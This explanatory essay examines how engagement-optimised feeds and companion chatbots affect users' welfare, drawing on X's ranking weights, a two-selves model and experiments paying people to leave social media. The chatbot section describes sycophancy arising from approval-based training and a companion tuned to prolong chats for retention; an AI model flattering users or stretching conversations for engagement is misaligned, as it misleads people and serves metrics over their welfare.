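# Measuring the welfare effects of engagement-optimised recommender and companion systems beyond user satisfaction

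## What these systems optimise and what welfare might mean

A recommender system is software that chooses what to show each user from a pool of posts, videos, songs or news stories far too large to look through. A companion system is a chatbot that people use for company, emotional support or a continuing relationship, whether or not its makers built it for that. Companies tune many of these systems by engagement optimisation, which means choosing what the system shows or says to raise predicted clicks, time spent, replies or return visits. They also collect user-reported satisfaction through star ratings, thumbs-up buttons and short surveys about the product. It is hard to tell whether engagement or reported satisfaction tracks the systems' effects on people's lives, because users do not notice some effects, and others fall on friends, communities and people who never open the app.

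Engagement became the standard signal because most people will not rate everything they read or watch. GroupLens, a 1990s recommender for the discussion network Usenet, asked readers to score messages with a single keystroke, and Netflix began with star ratings. Designers later turned to clicks and purchases, which users produce anyway, according to Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*, an account of a 2020 workshop the non-profit held with 40 researchers, product managers and others.

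### How a feed ranks posts

X, the social network that used to be Twitter, offers an unusually good view of the mechanism because the company publishes much of its ranking code. In the description that X (2026) attached to its May release, the system first gathers candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. A neural network takes in the user's recent likes, replies and shares. For every candidate it estimates the chance that this user will take each of a list of actions, such as liking the post, replying, lingering over it, following its author, or muting, blocking or reporting. The system then multiplies each chance by a weight, adds up the products and sorts the posts by the total:

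$$\text{Score} = \sum_i w_i \times P(\text{action}_i)$$

Here $P(\text{action}_i)$ is the predicted chance of an action and $w_i$ is its weight. Likes and replies have positive weights, and blocks and reports have negative ones.

X released the weights themselves in August 2026, as Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* noted. Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, lists 20 points for copying a post's link to share it, 5 for a reply, 4 for a follow, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. A report carries −234, according to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the same code. Now take three posts from accounts the user follows, with invented chances:

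| Post | Like (0.5) | Reply (5) | Copied link (20) | Report (−234) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A columnist's jibe at the other party's voters | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.004 | 0.0005 | 0.583 |
| An explainer on the new bus timetable | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.015 | 0 | 0.390 |
| A friend's holiday photo | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.320 |

The jibe scores 0.02 + 0.60 + 0.08 − 0.117 = 0.583 and goes to the top of the feed. The photo goes to the bottom, although it is by far the post the user is most likely to like. Replies determine this order, and an angry reply adds as many points as a warm one.

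Each weight multiplies the predicted probability that a particular viewer will take an action, not the number of people who have already taken it. Some readers of the code missed this, divided the size of the report weight (234) by the like weight (0.5), and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. As JOPR explains, reports are so rare that their predicted probability needs a large multiplier to affect the ranking at all.

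Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026) quotes a post in which Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, named the reply predictor as the largest contributor to "ragebait" (posts that provoke anger and so draw responses). Bier also said that X had boosted the predictor 15x for friends' posts the month before. JOPR found that the code instead adds 15 to the reply weight of 5 for original posts between people who follow each other, which makes the weight 20, or four times as large. If the friend in the example follows the user back, this change alone raises the photo's score from 0.32 to 0.77 and moves it from last place to first.

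X's staff keep adjusting these weights. Mick reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that by early December 2026 a like had a weight of 0.708, and the weight on "not interested" had gone from −43.2 in August to −55.72. X had also begun to label posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks so that those responses would earn no points, although Mick could not confirm from the public code that the final switch was on. Fishing for responses is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that once a measure becomes a target, people aim at the measure and it stops indicating what it used to.

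The formula leaves some things out. Further rules act after the sum: X multiplies the scores of strangers' posts by 0.75, for instance, and marks down the second and third post by the same author. Nor does a score translate into an audience. Writing about Twitter's 2023 formula in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan pointed out that doubling a post's score may more or less than double its reach, because users respond to what they see and the system responds to them. Narayanan was glad to find that the 2023 formula apparently left out lingering, since people linger over things they would never choose to share. The 2026 code has a term for it, at 0.004 points per second. (Outsiders also have no way to check that the published code is the code X runs.)

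Recommender systems can also optimise for user satisfaction. Facebook has asked users whether particular posts were "worth your time", and YouTube has asked how satisfied they were with its recommendations. Engineers train a model to predict the answers and give its predictions a weight alongside clicks and likes. When a system optimises for survey answers in this way, the survey is a poor independent check on that system. Surveys also provide limited data. Partnership on AI reports that frequent surveys tire people out and that some kinds of people are more likely to answer than others.

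### How chatbots come under similar pressure

A chatbot has no stock of posts to sort, but its developers also train it on predicted approval. In the usual method, people see two replies to the same message and pick the better one. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to give each reply a number $r$ such that

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If reply A scores one point higher than reply B, the model predicts that people will prefer A about 73% of the time. The developer then adjusts the chatbot over many rounds to produce high-scoring replies. The judgements may come from paid raters or from ordinary users pressing a thumbs-up button.

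People usually rate a single reply, within seconds or minutes of reading it. A reply that talks someone out of phoning her sister can get the same thumbs-up as one that talks her into it, and the reward model receives no information about what happens between the sisters afterwards. Such ratings can also favour sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user more than the facts warrant. Optimisation also reaches further in a chatbot than in a feed, because a recommender selects items that other people made, whereas a chatbot writes the item itself. Optimising for approval can therefore shape the chatbot's wording, warmth and advice.

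The other pressure is commercial. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, observe that subscription services have to maximise retention, the share of customers who stay. The same holds for a chatbot funded by subscriptions. Suppose a company randomly assigns users to two versions of a companion, one that says goodnight when the user does and one that asks another question about the user's day. If more users of the second version are still subscribed after a month, the company has a reason to ship it, even if no one involved intended any effect on loneliness or attachment.

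Retention alone is not a bad sign, since people also return to a tool that sorts out their tax form in two minutes. A company's incentive to prolong use also depends on its business model. A company that sells advertising has more reason to want long sessions than one that charges a flat monthly fee and pays for the computing behind every extra reply. The subscription company may want customers to return the next day without wanting each conversation to run long.

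### Four things one could measure

Behaviour, such as clicks, minutes spent, replies and return visits, is the easiest thing to measure. User-reported satisfaction is what people say about the product or its output. Subjective wellbeing is how people feel and how they judge their own lives. Researchers measure it by questionnaire, often asking for a score from 0 to 10. Capability, an idea from the economist Amartya Sen, is a person's real opportunity to achieve something she has reason to value. Sen uses the term "functionings" for the things a person actually is or does, such as having friends or taking part in local politics.

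A hypothetical widower of seventy can no longer see well enough to drive. He talks to a companion app for two hours every evening and gives it five stars. He rates his life as a whole 7 out of 10, much as his neighbours rate theirs, because over the years he has stopped expecting more. His old friends live twenty miles away, and his former choir meets at eight, two hours after the last bus leaves. He scores high on behaviour and satisfaction and fairly well on subjective wellbeing, but his capability for human company is low.

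The man next door might use the same app for the same two hours and give the same score of 7 out of 10, but have a car and good eyesight. He could go to the choir but prefers to stay in. Only a measure of capability would distinguish the two men. Counting evenings spent with friends would give the same result for both, since they both stay at home.

In *It's Time to Rethink the Assumptions That Guide the Design of Tech*, Sgarro and Ramachandran (2025) trace the reliance on behaviour to an assumption from economics that people's choices reveal what they prefer, and that what they prefer is good for them. By this reasoning, people who watch YouTube wanted to spend their time that way, so the time was well spent. They argue that replacing clicks with satisfaction scores does little to solve the problem, because a rating records a state of mind. Someone with low vision or poor internet access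 may have adapted to it and report the same contentment as someone without those disadvantages. Economists and philosophers call this an adaptive preference.

This objection also applies to wellbeing questionnaires, since the widower's 7 is as much a product of adjustment as his five stars. One could reply that if he judges his life to be going well, it is presumptuous to overrule him. Recording both his opportunities and his own judgement partly resolves this. The OECD's Better Life Index, which Partnership on AI cites, includes crime rates alongside surveys of whether people feel safe walking alone at night. People can also feel worse while their opportunities improve. A student may feel dreadful in the month before her nursing exams even though the range of lives open to her is growing.

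### Where the measures come apart

A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from what a person does, and a stated preference is one that the person reports when asked. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh et al., 2026) compared the two on X. According to Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), the team surveyed 715 randomly selected users on a standard scale of 19 values, ranging from humility to hedonism, and scored the posts in each user's "Following" feed and algorithmic "For You" feed against the answers. Posts that clashed with a user's values were more likely to reach the algorithmic feed than posts that matched them. The researchers' explanation is that people engage more with what they disagree with, and that the algorithm treats all engagement as a sign that they want more.

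In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants chose the values that their feeds should promote, and the resulting order had no correlation with the engagement order. That would mean engagement ranking is unrelated to stated values, whereas Epstein and colleagues found that it tended to work against them. Both results may hold, since the two studies made different comparisons. The young adults interviewed for *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) themselves distinguished between content that gets engagement and content that an ideal feed would put first.

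None of this shows that stated preferences are the better guide. People may describe the feed they wish they wanted, and Epstein has warned that feeds ranked by users' own values could do little more than echo their tastes. Bier says that X has changed its algorithm since the study and that ragebait has fallen sharply, but X had not formally responded to the research when Engadget reported on it.

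A person can sincerely want something and be mistaken about how it affects her. Stray and colleagues raise the case of a user with an eating disorder who asks for dieting videos. Her clicks match her request, and she might also report satisfaction in a survey, but if the videos make her illness worse, all three signals are misleading about her welfare. Such effects are hard to detect partly because users give ratings immediately while harm or benefit may take months to appear, and partly because nobody can observe how she would have fared without the app.

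Users may never experience some effects as good or bad. Nature Asia's *X’s algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) summarises an experiment with nearly 5,000 X users in which turning on the algorithmic feed appeared to shift political opinions in a conservative direction. The shift persisted after people went back to a chronological feed. A user could enjoy both feeds equally and rate them the same.

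**Effects on users and on other people.** An effect on others is a gain or loss that one person's use of a system causes someone else. Suppose three friends meet on Thursdays until one of them starts to prefer spending the evening with a chatbot. He may be right that he is happier, but the other two have lost something, and a survey of the chatbot's users would not measure that loss. Other people can also benefit, since a man who rehearses an apology with a chatbot may go on to make it.

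Stray and colleagues count non-users among the people whose values should shape a recommender, and they warn that focusing only on individual wellbeing can leave society worse off. Stanford HAI's *Tuning Our Algorithmic Amplifiers* goes further and argues that engagement signals, surveys and wellbeing measures all focus on individual values, so designers who want a feed to serve societal values have to model those directly. If that is right, better user questionnaires will do little to close the gap on societal values, though they will narrow the others.

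### Experiments, correlations and an effect of 0.1 SD

Suppose a survey finds that heavy users of companion systems are lonelier than other people. The chatbots may have replaced time with friends, or lonely people may have sought out chatbots, and the correlation alone cannot show which. An experiment can, because the researcher randomly assigns who uses the system. With enough people, the two groups start out alike on average, even in respects nobody measured, so a later difference too large to be due to chance must come from the assignment.

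IEEE 7010, an engineering standard on wellbeing and AI, recommends an intermediate design, which involves measuring users' wellbeing before and after a product change and comparing the difference with that in a control group of non-users. This removes differences between the groups that stay fixed over time, but the wellbeing of people who chose the product may already have been changing differently, for example because they were recovering from a divorce.

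In experiments on individuals, if half of a circle of friends leaves a social network, those who stay see fewer posts in their feeds, so the experiment compares two groups that have both changed. Such experiments also cannot show what would happen if everyone left.

Researchers usually report results in standard deviations (SD), the usual spread of scores in a group:

$$d = \frac{\text{mean of treated group} - \text{mean of control group}}{\text{SD}}$$

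If life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10 has an SD of 2, an effect of 0.1 SD is 0.2 points, a change few people would notice in themselves. If scores are normally distributed, it would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 54th percentile. A randomly chosen treated person would score higher than a randomly chosen untreated person about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if the treatment had no effect.

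An average loss of 0.1 SD in wellbeing can still matter across a large population. If everyone's score fell by that amount, the share of users below the level that previously marked the worst-off 5% would rise to about 6.1%. On a platform with 100 million users, that is roughly 1.1 million more people. The same average could also come from a very uneven pattern, in which one user in ten loses a full SD and the rest lose nothing.

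Effects this small are hard to detect. A trial with 100 people in each group has a margin of error of about 0.28 SD, so an estimate of zero would not rule out a benefit of 0.1 SD or a harm of 0.2 SD. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.1 SD, researchers need about 1,600 people in each group.

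## Twitter's timeline compared with what users say they want

In February 2023 Twitter users could choose between a timeline that ranked posts by predicted engagement and one that showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, collected both timelines from 806 American users and asked them about each post. A feed can be angry because the user follows angry people or because the ranking favours the angriest posts available. Comparing the two timelines helps to separate these causes, since the chronological one already reflects whom the user follows.

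Participants installed a browser extension that covered the page while it copied the first ten tweets of their engagement timeline. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts each participant followed. Participants then saw the tweets from both timelines mixed together in random order, and rated how angry, sad, anxious or happy the author seemed and how the tweet made them feel. For political tweets, they also reported whether the author was attacking the opposing side, and whether they now felt better or worse about people on the left and the right. For every tweet, they said whether they wanted to see others like it (yes, indifferent or no). Some people took part up to four times over two weeks, for a total of 1,730 pairs of timelines.

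| Average per tweet | Chronological | Engagement-ranked | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author's anger (0 to 4) | 0.352 | 0.545 | +0.47 SD |
| Reader's anger (0 to 4) | 0.306 | 0.412 | +0.27 SD |
| Share attacking the opposing side | 8.5% | 11.6% | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's feeling about political opponents (−2 to +2) | −0.108 | −0.147 | −0.17 SD |
| Wish to see such tweets, all topics (−1 to +1) | 0.507 | 0.526 | +0.06 SD |
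| Wish to see such tweets, politics only (−1 to +1) | 0.519 | 0.465 | −0.18 SD |

The SD here measures how much users' averages over about ten tweets vary. These averages vary less than scores for single tweets, so the effects look bigger in SDs than on the original scales. Readers' average anger was well below 1, the score for "slightly" angry, in both timelines. The engagement timeline left readers a little happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. The researchers had expected it to improve people's mood, because companies test whether their rankings bring users back.

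Across all topics, users wanted the tweets in the engagement timeline very slightly more than those in the chronological timeline, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological timeline. Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement timeline, so users' stated preference about political tweets conflicts with their revealed preference. Even so, the political tweets in the engagement timeline scored 0.465, which means that "yes" answers outnumbered "no" answers by a wide margin.

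The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats (56% compared with 43%) than Twitter users in a national election survey. They might also have misjudged the tone of tweets, so the researchers put the same questions about content to GPT-4, a language model, and got a similar pattern.

### A timeline built from users' answers

Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline from the same tweets. They scored each "yes" as 1, each "indifferent" as 0 and each "no" as −1, and kept each user's ten highest-scoring tweets out of roughly twenty. This timeline had less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness, and fewer partisan or hostile tweets than the engagement timeline.

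It also favoured the user's own side. Nearly all the fall in partisanship came from dropping tweets by political opponents, and nearly all the fall in hostility from dropping attacks on the user's own side. A Democrat's version would tend to lose a Republican's attack on Democrats but keep a Democrat's attack on Republicans. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same, and the effect on how readers felt about either side did not differ significantly from that of the engagement timeline.

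A small change to how the ranking broke ties removed much of this problem. Ties mattered a good deal because an average score of about 0.5 implies that at least half the answers were "yes", so many users must have had more wanted tweets than places to fill. The ranking first broke ties at random. When it instead favoured tweets without hostility, attacks on opponents fell sharply and exposure to the user's own side did not rise. Users lost nothing they had asked for, at least on this coarse three-point scale. However, the pool of tweets was small and engagement ranking had picked about half of it, so it may have held few civil tweets from the other side. A platform that can draw on thousands of posts might get a different result.

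An earlier Facebook study by Agan and colleagues found the reverse for race and religion. Ranking by engagement showed people more of their own group than ranking by stated preference did. Milli and colleagues suggest that people's preference for their own political side may be partly deliberate, and not just a reflex they would correct if they thought about it.

### A user with two selves

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) bases a mathematical model on the distinction between reflex and deliberate choice. It compares a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing a guest empty it. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away. Even a well-meaning host would make this mistake, and the model likewise assumes a company that wants only to make users happy but can observe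 only what they do.

The user in the model has an impulsive self and a reflective self. Each item has a chance $p$ of appealing to the impulsive self, in which case the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. Its appetite is limited, and after each item there is a chance $q$ that it still wants more. While that appetite lasts, an item is worth $\bar v$ on average, and afterwards it is worth nothing. Every item also costs $W$, the value of whatever the user would otherwise be doing. The expected number of items consumed, $T$, and the expected net value to the reflective self, $S$, are then

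$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad S = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

The first term in each formula covers the items the reflective self wants, and the second covers the extra items the user consumes on impulse. If $S$ would be negative, the reflective self foresees this and the user stays away, so both quantities are zero.

Suppose a cyclist watches repair videos in the evening, and set $W$ at 1. The numbers are invented.

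| Feed | $\bar v$ | $q$ | $p$ | Videos watched | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary videos | 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Clearer tutorials | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 5 |
| Clips that end on a cliffhanger | 1.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 0.5 |

On reflection, she wants five videos from the ordinary feed and gains 2 − 1 = 1 from each. She then watches a sixth on impulse, which lowers her total gain by 1, to 4. The clearer tutorials are each worth twice as much and answer her question sooner, so she watches half as many videos and is better off. The cliffhanger clips are slightly worse than the ordinary videos but much harder to stop watching, so she watches nine and gains almost nothing. A company that compared the three feeds by viewing time would choose the clips.

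If the company then made the clips even more gripping and raised $p$ to 0.85, the net value would turn negative and she would quit. Her viewing time would have climbed steadily until it dropped to zero, with no earlier sign of trouble in the company's data.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the most engaging feed can differ from the most valuable one in only two ways. It either has a stronger pull on the impulsive self or keeps the reflective self interested for longer with items that are worth less. In their model, if the more gripping videos are also better, making the feed more gripping can raise the net value up to a point and then lower it.

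The audit partly matches the model. Only the political tweets resemble the cliffhanger clips, since the ranking that kept people on Twitter longer also selected political tweets that they wanted less. Milli and colleagues also asked users about single tweets, not whether a whole session had been worth the time, which is what $S$ stands for.

Under the model, a company could also use surveys without asking about every post, by asking people how satisfied they are after sessions of different lengths. In the example, net value rises with session length for the ordinary feed and falls for the cliffhanger clips. The fall is only 0.05 per extra video, which noise in the survey answers could easily hide.

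Alternatively, the company can ask people how long they want to spend on the app and compare that with how long they actually spend. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long Term User Value* (2025) treats widespread regret as a sign that a platform's design is not serving its users' long-term preferences. Regret works better as a warning than as something to minimise, because people who never open the app have no regret about using it.

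All of this depends on treating the reflective self's preferences as the user's real ones. Kleinberg and colleagues assume this, and their model provides no evidence for it. They also assume that the reflective self can predict how the evening will go. Someone who underestimates her own impulsiveness would keep opening the cliffhanger feed long after it stopped being worth her time, and the sudden exit that might alert the company would come late or never.

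### Whether it is enough to ask

Even a sincere and careful rating may measure the wrong thing. Marker, Lehman and Schwartz (2026) tested this in *Beyond Satisfaction* using books, because readers spend a long time with one fixed text and often write at length about it. They paired a large collection of Goodreads reviews with the full texts of the books. They used the language of the reviews to estimate how much readers expressed facets of wellbeing, such as meaning and accomplishment, and compared these estimates with star ratings and with how positive the wording was.

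Ratings and positive wording tracked most facets of wellbeing only loosely. They tracked immediate pleasure more closely than the more lasting kinds of wellbeing, which psychologists call eudaimonic. A reader might give five stars to a thriller she enjoyed for two evenings and three to a hard book she was still thinking about a year later. Readers have hours or days to form a view of a book, so the quicker ratings people give feeds and chatbots may well track wellbeing even less closely.

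Marker and colleagues also looked at which kinds of books received which kinds of reviews. Themes related to values and institutions, such as religion, had a correlation of 0.35 with expressions of meaning, and incivility had an average correlation of −0.15 with wellbeing. These correlations are weaker evidence of how books affect people. A review of a book about faith will contain words about meaning partly because the book does, and people who look for meaning choose such books. The whole study measures wellbeing as reviewers expressed it and did not track how reviewers' lives went. It still gives a reason to doubt that a rating can stand in for every kind of wellbeing, although companies often use ratings that way.

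*Design Sketches* (2026), from the research group Forethought, describes "aligned recommender systems" whose users would still be glad, weeks afterwards, to have seen what the feed showed them. The system would ask users a few days later, when the pleasure had worn off, which items had turned out to be worthwhile, and would occasionally interview them at greater length. It would also note which items led people to others they valued and which led to an evening that felt empty. From these sparse answers, it would learn to predict which items users would endorse, using signals that are easier to collect. Users could also ask for something light or challenging.

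In the two-selves model, a delayed question is put to the reflective self. It could catch the cliffhanger clips, and it would lead to a fairer assessment of the three-star book. Forethought admits that people may struggle to recall which items helped them, and that a good system needs a lot of data that only a good system could gather. Sparse data also bring back the original difficulty in another form. If someone sees 200 posts a day and answers questions about five a week, the system has direct answers for fewer than one post in 250. It has to predict the rest from behaviour, and the ranking will favour posts that it overrates.

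Money is another obstacle. *The Surprising Power and Complexity of Aligned Recommendations* (Griffith), an engineer's reply to Forethought, describes a recommendation page at a job-listings site. The page simply showed people the jobs that others with similar interests had looked at. It worked so well that it drew visitors away from the paid search page and cost the company thousands of dollars a day. Employers still paid the site for good matches, so a user who found a job and never returned counted as a success. A dating app that charges by the month, by contrast, loses a customer whenever it succeeds. Griffith concludes that better prediction will not help much unless whoever pays for the system benefits when users do well. This is one engineer's recollection, but the job-seeker is a real counterpart to the cyclist, who watched fewer videos when the tutorials were clearer and was better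 off.

Delayed endorsement still measures only what a user thinks of her own feed. Forethought concedes that people can endorse decisions that are bad for the world, but is inclined to think it better on the whole that people decide well by their own standards. The timeline that Milli and colleagues built from users' answers gives some reason for caution, because it still contained attacks on the other side. Users gave those answers immediately, and a few weeks later they might regret some of that hostility or be satisfied with it. Either way, the people attacked would have no say. The Knight-Georgetown Institute suggests that small groups of users could deliberate at length on what a platform should optimise, and the company could apply their conclusions to everyone. Such a group could at least choose to discuss effects on other people.

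### Switching X users between feeds

A feed can also change the views of the users asked to endorse it. The best evidence comes from the experiment with nearly 5,000 American X users in the summer of 2023, described in full in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned people to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. About 76% had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand and 24% the chronological one, so the researchers could study the effects of both turning the algorithm on and turning it off.

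Turning on the algorithmic feed raised engagement by 0.14 SD and moved answers about policy and current events 0.12 SD in a conservative direction. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, 25.2% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed. Of those who switched, 40.9% had a negative view of Ukraine's president, compared with 33.4% of those who stayed. Turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect in the other direction.

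Gauthier and colleagues trace the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Users who switched to the algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts would then also appear in a chronological feed. At the end of the experiment, a chronological feed would have shown these users 60% more posts from conservative accounts than it would have shown people who had never switched. The effect could therefore plausibly last after a user turns the algorithm off, although nobody in the experiment turned it on and then off again. People who had originally chosen the chronological feed may also differ from the rest in ways the researchers could not measure, such as a stronger wish for control.

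This finding complicates the Twitter audit, in which Milli and colleagues treated the chronological timeline as a record of what users had chosen. They acknowledge that the algorithm may have influenced whom those users followed. If it did, the baseline already included some of its effect, and the gap between the two timelines may understate the ranking's long-term effect.

The experiment found no significant change in partisanship or in hostility between the parties, whereas the audit found that people felt worse about their political opponents right after reading engagement-ranked tweets. Such reactions may fade, or seven weeks may be too short to change a settled attitude. However, browser-extension experiments such as *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) have changed such attitudes slightly by re-ranking posts.

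Switching feeds also had no significant effect on subjective wellbeing. For people who turned the algorithm on, the estimate was a decline of 0.033 SD. The published p-value implies a margin of error of about 0.07 SD, so the true effect could range from a loss of about 0.1 SD to a small gain. The same people's political opinions did change measurably over the same weeks.

A change of opinion is not in itself a harm, since some of those who switched may have met good arguments they had not heard before, but it makes later endorsement harder to interpret. Imagine a user who turned the algorithm on in July, began to follow a dozen activists, and says in September that she is glad to have seen their posts. She is judging the posts by opinions they helped to form, a problem related to adaptive preferences. If the researchers had asked her in July what she wanted to see, the feed's influence over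 those weeks would not have affected her answer, but she would have been judging posts she had not yet read.

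## Paying people to leave social media

Economists can measure what an app is worth to someone by offering her money to give it up, which is a stricter test than a survey. The smallest payment she will take is her willingness to accept. For a free app, economists count this payment as her consumer surplus, the value she gets from a product beyond what she pays for it. Like a click, the payment is a revealed preference, but she has to weigh the whole app against cash.

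To make truthful answers the best strategy, researchers often have a computer draw the offer at random after the user has named her price for leaving. If the offer is higher than her price, she receives the full offer and has to leave, and if it is lower, she stays and gets nothing. Suppose four weeks of Facebook are worth $60 to her. If she asks for $100 and the computer offers $80, she misses a deal that would have left her $20 better off. If she asks for $40 and the offer is $50, she has to leave for $10 less than Facebook is worth to her.

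### Four weeks without Facebook

Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, combined such prices with an experiment. They recruited people through Facebook advertisements and paid a randomly chosen group to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. The median price for leaving was $100.

People who left spent less time online and more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. Their subjective wellbeing rose. They also knew less about the news, and their opinions on political issues became 0.10 SD less polarised.

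People demanded a substantial sum to give up Facebook and then felt slightly better without it. They may have overrated it. After the break they put a lower price on it, and they still used it much less once the payments had stopped. In the two-selves model of Kleinberg and colleagues, a user whose impulsive self keeps her scrolling could easily overrate an app in this way.

But the payment people require to leave also reflects things that a mood questionnaire does not measure. A father may feel calmer without Facebook and still want to know that his daughter's school has closed for snow. The fall in news knowledge suggests that people lost something they had reason to value, even if losing it did not make them sadder.

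### The experiment before the 2020 election

Two years later, academics and staff at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran a much larger version with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They offered a random 27% of participants $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the presidential election, and offered the rest $25 to stay off for just the first week. The comparison therefore measures the effect of five extra weeks away. Meta paid for the study but could not block publication, and the academics controlled the analysis.

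In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) measured mood by asking people how much of the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious, with five possible answers from "never" to "all of the time". *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) covers the political outcomes.

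| Effect of leaving, in SD | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Better emotional state | +0.060 | +0.041 |
| Political participation | −0.167 | −0.090 |
| Political knowledge, all questions | −0.033 | close to zero |
| Favouring one's own party's people over the other's | −0.031 | −0.030 |

The team tested 61 outcomes, so a few were bound to look significant by chance. After a correction for this, the two effects on participation and Facebook's effect on mood remain significant, but Instagram's effect on mood does not.

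Facebook's small effect on knowledge is the net result of two larger effects that partly cancel out. People who left were 0.098 SD worse at telling real news events from invented ones. Fewer of them knew, for instance, that undercover agents had foiled a plot to kidnap the governor of Michigan. They may have become better at rejecting false stories, such as the claim that the election involved millions of fraudulent ballots, but this effect (0.042 SD) could be due to chance.

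Political participation fell mainly because people posted less about politics and signed fewer petitions online. Turnout changed by less than about 1.6 percentage points, if at all. Mood scores don't measure any loss to the people the petitions were meant to help.

The experiment did not reproduce the earlier fall in polarisation over issues, and its estimates rule out a change of more than 0.04 SD. Allcott and colleagues suggest that in a presidential year people hear so much about politics elsewhere that one platform makes little difference. The new survey also asked about different issues.

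About a quarter of participants agreed to phone tracking. Among them, people who left Facebook used it 37 minutes less a day, but their total time on phone apps fell by only 9 minutes. People who left Instagram used it 20 minutes less a day, and their total hardly changed. The Instagram result therefore compares Instagram with TikTok, YouTube and the web browser, and is weak evidence about life without social media. The tracking data also cast some doubt on the extra hours with friends in the 2018 experiment, which relied on self-reports.

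### Whether 0.06 SD matters

*Is this a lot or a little?* (2025), a Marginal Revolution blog post on these results, raises the question of how large the effects are. Leaving either platform improved the answer to each mood question by an average of 0.038 points on a scale from 0 to 4. This is equivalent to 38 in every thousand people saying they had felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". The Facebook effect would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 52nd percentile. Compared with the average effect of psychological interventions such as mindfulness training, the Facebook effect is about 22% as large and the Instagram effect about 15%.

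Leaving Instagram improved mood by 0.111 SD among women aged 18 to 24, more than twice the estimate for any other group of Instagram users. This fits a common worry about Instagram, but the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance, and the differences between the groups could be due to chance (p = 0.062).

Allcott and colleagues found seven earlier experiments in which people gave up social media for at least a week. The estimates ranged from 0.02 SD in a trial with 151 people to 0.47 SD in one with 140, with a weighted average of 0.11 SD. Small trials give erratic results, and journals are more likely to publish the striking ones, so I expect the true average to be closer to the figures from 2020.

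Even those figures come from an unusual group. Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users, and about one in 530 entered the main sample, where everyone had agreed to leave for $25 a week. If the 2018 median price of $100 for four weeks still held in 2020, this condition would have excluded roughly half of all users, especially those who expected to miss Facebook most. The researchers weighted the sample to resemble other users in race, party, education and platform use, but they could not weight it by how much people would miss their friends' posts.

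The effect of expectations is harder to rule out. Participants knew that they had left, many had presumably heard that social media makes people unhappy, and there is no placebo for quitting. The researchers had the control group leave for a week as well, so that everyone would feel part of the same kind of study. But the people who left for longer still knew it, and they stood to receive $125 more. The whole effect amounts to 38 changed answers in a thousand, so slightly overoptimistic answers could account for much of it.

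People's later behaviour is better evidence that something changed, because Meta recorded it directly. In the weeks after the payments ended, the people who had left for longer spent 23% less time on Facebook and 15% less on Instagram than the control group. They may have decided that the platforms were not worth the time, or they may have lost the habit.

Five weeks may also be too short for the most important consequences to appear, as may the two weeks in a later experiment with AI assistants. People can break a habit in a few weeks, but they are unlikely to drift away from an old friend or make a new one.

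### Three prices for the same app

In all these experiments, people leave a network that others keep using. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) asked how the payment people want for leaving changes if others leave too. In the summer of 2023, they had American college students name three prices for giving up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, after a practice round with Uber.

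| What the student puts a price on | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Quitting alone | $55 | $47 |
| Quitting when researchers have also asked the other participating students to quit for pay | $39 | $37 |
| Switching the app off for all participating students, herself included | −$24 | −$6 |

These are averages among users of each app, and a negative price means that they would pay to have the app switched off across campus. For example, a student who prefers a campus without TikTok to a campus with TikTok and $40 for herself is in effect paying $40. The researchers promised the other students exactly the payments they had asked for, so that she would have no reason to choose for their sake.

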